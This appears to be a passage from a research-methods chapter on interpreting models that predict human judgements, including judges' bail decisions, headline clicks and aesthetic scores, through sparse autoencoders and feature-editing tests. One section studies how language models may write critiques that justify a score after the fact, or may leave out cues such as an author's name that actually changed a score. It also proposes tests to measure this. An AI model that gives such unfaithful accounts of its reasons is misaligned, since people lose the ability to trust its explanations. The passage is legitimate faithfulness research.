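In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) compare this danger to a Rorschach test, and they had outside participants do the naming. They studied how judges decide whether to jail defendants before trial. Though unrelated to the arts, the case is useful here because they followed a hidden visual feature through four stages: a network picked it up, one group of people named it, a second group rated it, and an experiment tested its effect. A judge's decision, like a click or a rating, is a human response that may depend on appearance in ways nobody reports.

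The network learned to predict judges' decisions, not defendants' behaviour, from defendants' police photographs alone. In 9,604 cases outside the training data, its predictions accounted for 3.3% of the variation in decisions. That is a small share, but the decisions are hard to predict. Age, sex, race, skin tone and four traits from earlier psychology research, such as how trustworthy a face looks, together accounted for 1.6%.

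To find out what the network had picked up, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained an image generator on the photographs, so that its pictures looked like real police photographs.
2. Starting from a generated face, a program moved through the generator's space in the direction that raised or lowered the predicted chance of jail. In one pair the prediction ranged from 13% to 41%, compared with an average jailing rate of 23%.
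3. Fifty-four participants each looked at 50 such pairs and guessed which defendant would go to jail. They received feedback after each guess and payment for correct ones. They began close to chance and reached 67% after 30 pairs.
4. The participants described the differences in their own words, and three assistants who did not know the findings grouped the answers.

The researchers first tried the procedure on a network that predicted age. Participants picked the older face 98% of the time, and 82% of their descriptions mentioned age or hair colour, so the procedure could recover a known feature.

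For the jail predictions, nearly 40% of participants named how well-groomed the defendant looked. To check this, Ludwig and Mullainathan had 343 other people rate grooming in all 32,881 photographs. Better-groomed defendants did have lower predicted risk. The researchers then trained a new network on pairs of defendants matched for grooming and skin tone, and repeated the procedure. This time about 22% of the comments referred to how heavy or full the face looked, and heavier faces had lower predicted risk.

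| Features | Share of the variation in the network's predictions |
|---|---|
| Well-groomed | 2.5% |
| Heavy-faced | 3.8% |
| Both | 6.0% |
| Previously known features and people's guesses | 22.3% |
| All of these | 27.3% |

Most of the 22.3% comes from the defendant's sex. After two rounds of naming, the named features still left about 73% of the variation in the predictions unexplained.

Noisy ratings explain little of this gap. Two people's grooming ratings of the same photograph correlated at only 0.14, but the average of about eleven ratings has a reliability of about 0.64. A perfect measure of grooming would therefore account for about 3.9% of the variation instead of 2.5%.

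The named features accounted for 2.2% of the variation in judges' decisions, and adding the network's predictions raised this to 3.9%, so the predictions contain information about the decisions that the named features leave out. Two rounds of the procedure are too few to show that people cannot interpret this information, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that the procedure could continue.

The morphing method misses any feature that the generator cannot draw or that participants cannot see. If a network relied on a faint pixel pattern, these pairs of faces would probably not reveal it.

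The two named features also predicted judges' decisions. The jailing rate differed by 5.5 percentage points between the best-groomed and worst-groomed quarters of defendants, and by 7 points between the heaviest-faced and least heavy-faced quarters. Both gaps are larger than the 4.8-point gap between people arrested for violent and nonviolent crimes.

In an experiment, participants playing the judge saw faces that the researchers had randomly altered in grooming or heaviness, along with randomly assigned criminal records. They were more likely to jail the less groomed and less heavy-faced defendants. This is evidence that grooming and heaviness affect how people judge a face, but the participants were not judges. Ludwig and Mullainathan say that only a field experiment could settle what happens in court.

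The researchers also asked 15 staff at a public defender's office and a legal aid society how judges decide. Nobody mentioned any aspect of appearance except race. After looking at pairs of photographs, a few mentioned grooming and one mentioned something like a heavy face. Yet their guesses about the judges' decisions were roughly as accurate as the network's. People could easily see grooming and heaviness but rarely gave them as reasons.

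### From headlines to described units

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for features that predict clicks on headlines. The website Upworthy had randomly shown visitors different headlines for the same article. From each of these tests, the researchers took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates and tried to predict which was which. Their method has five steps:

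1. An embedding model turns each headline into 1,536 numbers.
2. A sparse autoencoder rewrites those numbers as a few active units. The researchers used one with 256 units, of which at most eight could be active for any headline, and another with 32 units and at most four active.
3. Lasso regression selects the 20 units whose differences between the two headlines best predict the winner.
4. A language model reads ten texts that activate a unit strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and a smaller language model tests which description best sorts 200 examples.
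5. The smaller model marks new headlines for whether each description applies, and a regression tests whether these marks predict clicks.

The autoencoder's training does not involve clicks. It tries to make the active units sufficient to rebuild the embedding:

embedding = constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_M d_M + leftover

Here fᵢ is the activity of unit i, which is zero for most units, and dᵢ is that unit's direction in the embedding space. Training keeps the leftover small. Because only a few units can be active at once, each often comes to represent something people can describe.

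The last step of the method tests only the 20 short descriptions, without the embedding or the units. On the new headlines, 15 of the 20 were significant after a correction for multiple tests. Three other methods produced between one and five significant descriptions.

Headlines did better if they mentioned images or video, surprise or shock, or an embarrassing situation. They did worse if they asked the reader a question, raised environmental issues or described something that helped a community. Together, the 20 descriptions had an AUC of 0.69. Five hypotheses from an earlier study reached 0.59 on the same data, and adding the 15 significant descriptions to them raised the AUC to 0.70.

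Movva and colleagues also proved a limit on how much predictive power a description can lose. Call the difference in average outcome between texts with and without a feature its separation. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the separation of a unit and that of its description differ by at most

(1 − m) / s

where m is the lower of precision and recall, and s is the share of texts without the feature (the lower share, if the unit and the description differ). Suppose that a unit is active in 10% of headlines and has a separation of 0.20. If its description has a precision and recall of 90%, the loss is at most 0.10/0.90 = 0.11, so the description keeps a separation of at least 0.09.

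At 79%, which is close to the typical F-measure of the best descriptions in a test on restaurant reviews, the loss could be as high as 0.23, and the formula would guarantee nothing. Most of the significant headline features had separations between 0.09 and 0.16, so the test on new headlines is much better evidence than the formula.

The same test on restaurant reviews shows that a fluent description can mislead. For one unit, the language model's best description, about disputes over bills and refunds, accounted for 10% of the differences in ratings. Its worst, about the management's attempts to respond to a complaint, also sounds reasonable but accounted for only 0.3%.

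Descriptions still miss part of what the embedding contains. On headlines, the largest loss came from the autoencoder, which lowered the AUC by 0.08, a substantial amount given that the final descriptions score only 0.19 above chance. A larger autoencoder did not help, possibly because there were too few headlines to train it. The loss therefore doesn't show that the missing information cannot be put into words. Putting the selected units into words did not reduce accuracy on speeches from the US Congress, but it lowered explained variance by six percentage points on restaurant reviews.

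Like the randomised tests of thumbnails, Upworthy's tests do not show which part of a headline mattered, because a headline that mentions surprise may also be more specific. Movva and colleagues did not rewrite headlines, so their 15 findings are well-supported correlations. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) adapts the third step so that researchers can control for other factors when they select units. With photographs, they might control for account size. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also calls for combining the search for such hypotheses with formal tests.

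Researchers disagree about how useful sparse autoencoders are. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, accept that the method may be worse than others at acting on known concepts, but argue that it is especially good at finding unknown ones. They add that even if a unit in the autoencoder is unreliable, testing its description later can expose the problem. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used sparse autoencoders to compare the responses of different language models and found differences as simple as tables and corrupted characters.

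### Changing a unit inside a model

Sparse autoencoders also let researchers change one unit inside a network and see how the output changes. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) does this with image networks, including CLIP. One unit found in CLIP responds to pictures of Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the patterned pavement of Copacabana Beach, but not to Machu Picchu or the Argentine flag. People can easily name this feature, though no simple measurement of colour or texture would capture it.

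To test a unit, the researchers use the autoencoder to split the network's internal numbers for an image into active units and a leftover. They change one unit, recombine the units with the original leftover, and run the rest of the network on the result. Without the leftover, the output could change just because the autoencoder rebuilds the numbers imperfectly. Stevens and colleagues report that changing units for bird markings altered the predicted species as expected. They could also suppress "sand" or "grass" without affecting the rest of the scene.

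The same approach would suit the LAION predictor, whose score is a weighted sum of CLIP numbers. If w is its list of weights, substituting the autoencoder's formula for the embedding gives

score = constant + f₁(w · d₁) + … + f_M(w · d_M) + w · leftover

Each product w · dᵢ is how much the score changes when unit i rises by one. The last term is the part of the score that no unit accounts for. Researchers could train an autoencoder on these embeddings and measure how much each term contributes to differences in score between ordinary photographs. If the last term contributed little and people could describe the important units, they could name most of what the predictor uses. Unlike Liu and Wagemans's residual, this calculation would not depend on a list of concepts chosen in advance.

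Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built such a sum into a reward model for chatbot answers. The model multiplies each unit's activity by a learned weight and adds the results to get the score. GPT-4o wrote the descriptions of the units. One unit with a positive weight responds to calculations and programming, and another to ethical considerations. They report that changing the weights of safety-related units shifted the scores of the targeted answers but hardly affected others.

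That result confirms that the units contribute to the score, which the formula already guarantees. It is weaker evidence that the descriptions are accurate. GPT-4o's description of the programming unit covers scientific calculations, programming concepts and "narrative elements with a technical or structured theme". A description this broad could fit a large share of ordinary answers. A better test would be to rewrite an answer to make it more technical, without improving it, and check whether the unit becomes more active.

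A clear description can also reveal a possible shortcut. *SparseRM* (2025) lists the ten units most useful to a preference model that separates true from false answers. Four are directly about whether a statement is correct, and another responds to jokes and pranks. Jokes may often be false in the training data, but a joking tone doesn't make an answer wrong.

Researchers often check a unit's description more closely by asking a language model to predict, from the description alone, which words in a new text will activate the unit. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the correlation between these predictions and the unit's real activity measures how faithful the description is. To explain a score convincingly, researchers must also show that the unit affects the score, which this check does not test.

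### Heat maps that would look the same for another model

Heat maps highlight parts of an image but don't describe what matters about them. Ludwig and Mullainathan made one for their network that predicts age, and it highlighted almost the whole face, because nearly every part of a face changes with age. They also point out that a heat map doesn't show how an area would have to change. A map for a network that recognises cats may highlight the whiskers but not show whether longer whiskers would make the animal more or less like a cat. Stevens and colleagues add that heat maps suggest hypotheses without providing a natural way to test them.

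Some heat maps also depend more on the picture than on the model. A common method multiplies each pixel's value by the model's sensitivity to that pixel. In the invented example below, two predictors score a portrait taken at night. The heat is the brightness multiplied by the weight, ignoring the sign.

| Area | Brightness | Weight in predictor A | Heat for A | Weight in predictor B | Heat for B |
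|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dark sky | 2 | 9 | 18 | −1 | 2 |
| Dark coat | 5 | 8 | 40 | 3 | 15 |
| Lit face | 200 | 1 | 200 | −4 | 800 |

Both maps highlight the face. But predictor A gives the face its smallest weight, and predictor B lowers the score when the face gets brighter. Someone who saw only the maps might conclude that faces raise the score in both predictors.

A simple way to check a map of where a network responds is to replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and draw the map again. If the map looks much the same, it is weak evidence of what the network learned. Even a map that changes has passed only a minimum test, because it doesn't identify what the network responds to.

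*Explaining Automatic Image Assessment* (2025) compares networks trained on different versions of the same dataset instead of using maps of single pictures. This can show what information helps predict aesthetic scores, but an existing predictor may use different information.

### Reasons written after the score and before it

A language model can explain its score in a fluent written critique, which is easier to understand than a map and also easier to believe. If the model gives the score first, the critique cannot have influenced it, and may itself be influenced by the score, which is already part of the model's input when it writes the critique.

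Researchers can test whether a model's critique reflects the reasons for its score by changing the score before the model writes the critique. Suppose a model gives a story 8 out of 10, and researchers change the 8 to a 3. If the model then writes an equally confident critique of the story's weak plot and flat characters, its critiques are mostly justifications of whatever number precedes them. This would resemble the experiment in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. The test does not require access to the model's internals.

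A reasoning model writes its analysis before giving a score, so the analysis can affect the score, but it may still describe the reasons for the score poorly. The model may leave out something that changed the score or mention something that made little difference, as DeepSeek R1 did when it praised vocabulary.

Measuring omissions requires a cue whose effect researchers can establish. They could have a model score each story twice, with and without a famous author's name, and calculate

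disclosure rate = scores changed by the name and attributed to it / all scores changed by the name

For example, if adding the name changed the scores of 80 stories and the analysis gave the name as a reason for 24 of them, the disclosure rate would be 30%. Because a model can give different scores to the same text, researchers would need to score each version several times to know which changes came from the name. They would also need to check that the analysis gives the name as a reason for the score and doesn't just mention the author.

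Even if a model's explanations reliably mention an author's name when it affected the prediction, they may omit less obvious cues, such as sentence length or predictable wording. Researchers therefore have to measure disclosure separately for each cue they care about.

The opposite error is easier to measure. Researchers can edit the feature named in the model's explanation and have the model score the story again, as Moëll did. They should hide the original analysis from the model, or it may repeat its earlier reasons.

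### Editing the named feature

Researchers can test a feature's name the same way whether it came from a participant, a heat map or a language model. They edit the named feature in new works and check whether the score changes as the explanation predicted.

The LAION predictor's high scores for Cortès's paintings of Paris make a good test case because either the lamplight or the street scenes could explain them. The two explanations predict different results. The changes in score below are invented.

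| Edit | If lamplight matters | If the street matters | Average change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darken the lamps and their reflections | Falls | No change | −0.60 |
| Replace the street with a harbour lit the same way | No change | Falls | −0.05 |
| Darken an equal area elsewhere | No change | No change | −0.10 |

The third edit is a control. It is needed because Xu found that the LAION score fell when he made skin either lighter or darker, so almost any edit may lower a picture's score. The control accounts for 0.10 of the 0.60 drop, and the remaining 0.50 is evidence that the predictor uses lamplight. The second edit lowers the score by less than the control does, so it gives no evidence that the predictor uses the street.

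Whoever makes the edits should see only the written description, not the scores or pictures that inspired it. Otherwise the edits may include something the description leaves out. Researchers should also state in advance how much they expect the score to change, since a prediction of direction alone will be right half the time by luck. They should edit both strong and weak works, because a feature can matter a lot in a plain passage and hardly at all in a rich one.

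The studies of memorability, judges and headlines each omit part of this test. Goetschalckx and colleagues enlarged the subjects of pictures and measured people's memory, but did not report MemNet's scores for those pictures. Ludwig and Mullainathan linked grooming to their network's predictions through ratings of real photographs, and Movva and colleagues studied headlines as Upworthy had published them. The missing steps are fairly quick, because a computer can score thousands of edited works in minutes.

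To find out whether the feature also affects an audience, researchers still have to show people the edited works, as in the memory game and the experiment where participants played the judge.

When a test fails, the description may be wrong or too vague for an editor to follow, so the feature may still be interpretable. The next step is to show people more examples and try a new description. A feature would be a serious candidate for being uninterpretable if a program could reliably change the score by altering it, but several groups of people, given plenty of examples and feedback, could not describe it well enough for anyone else to do the same.
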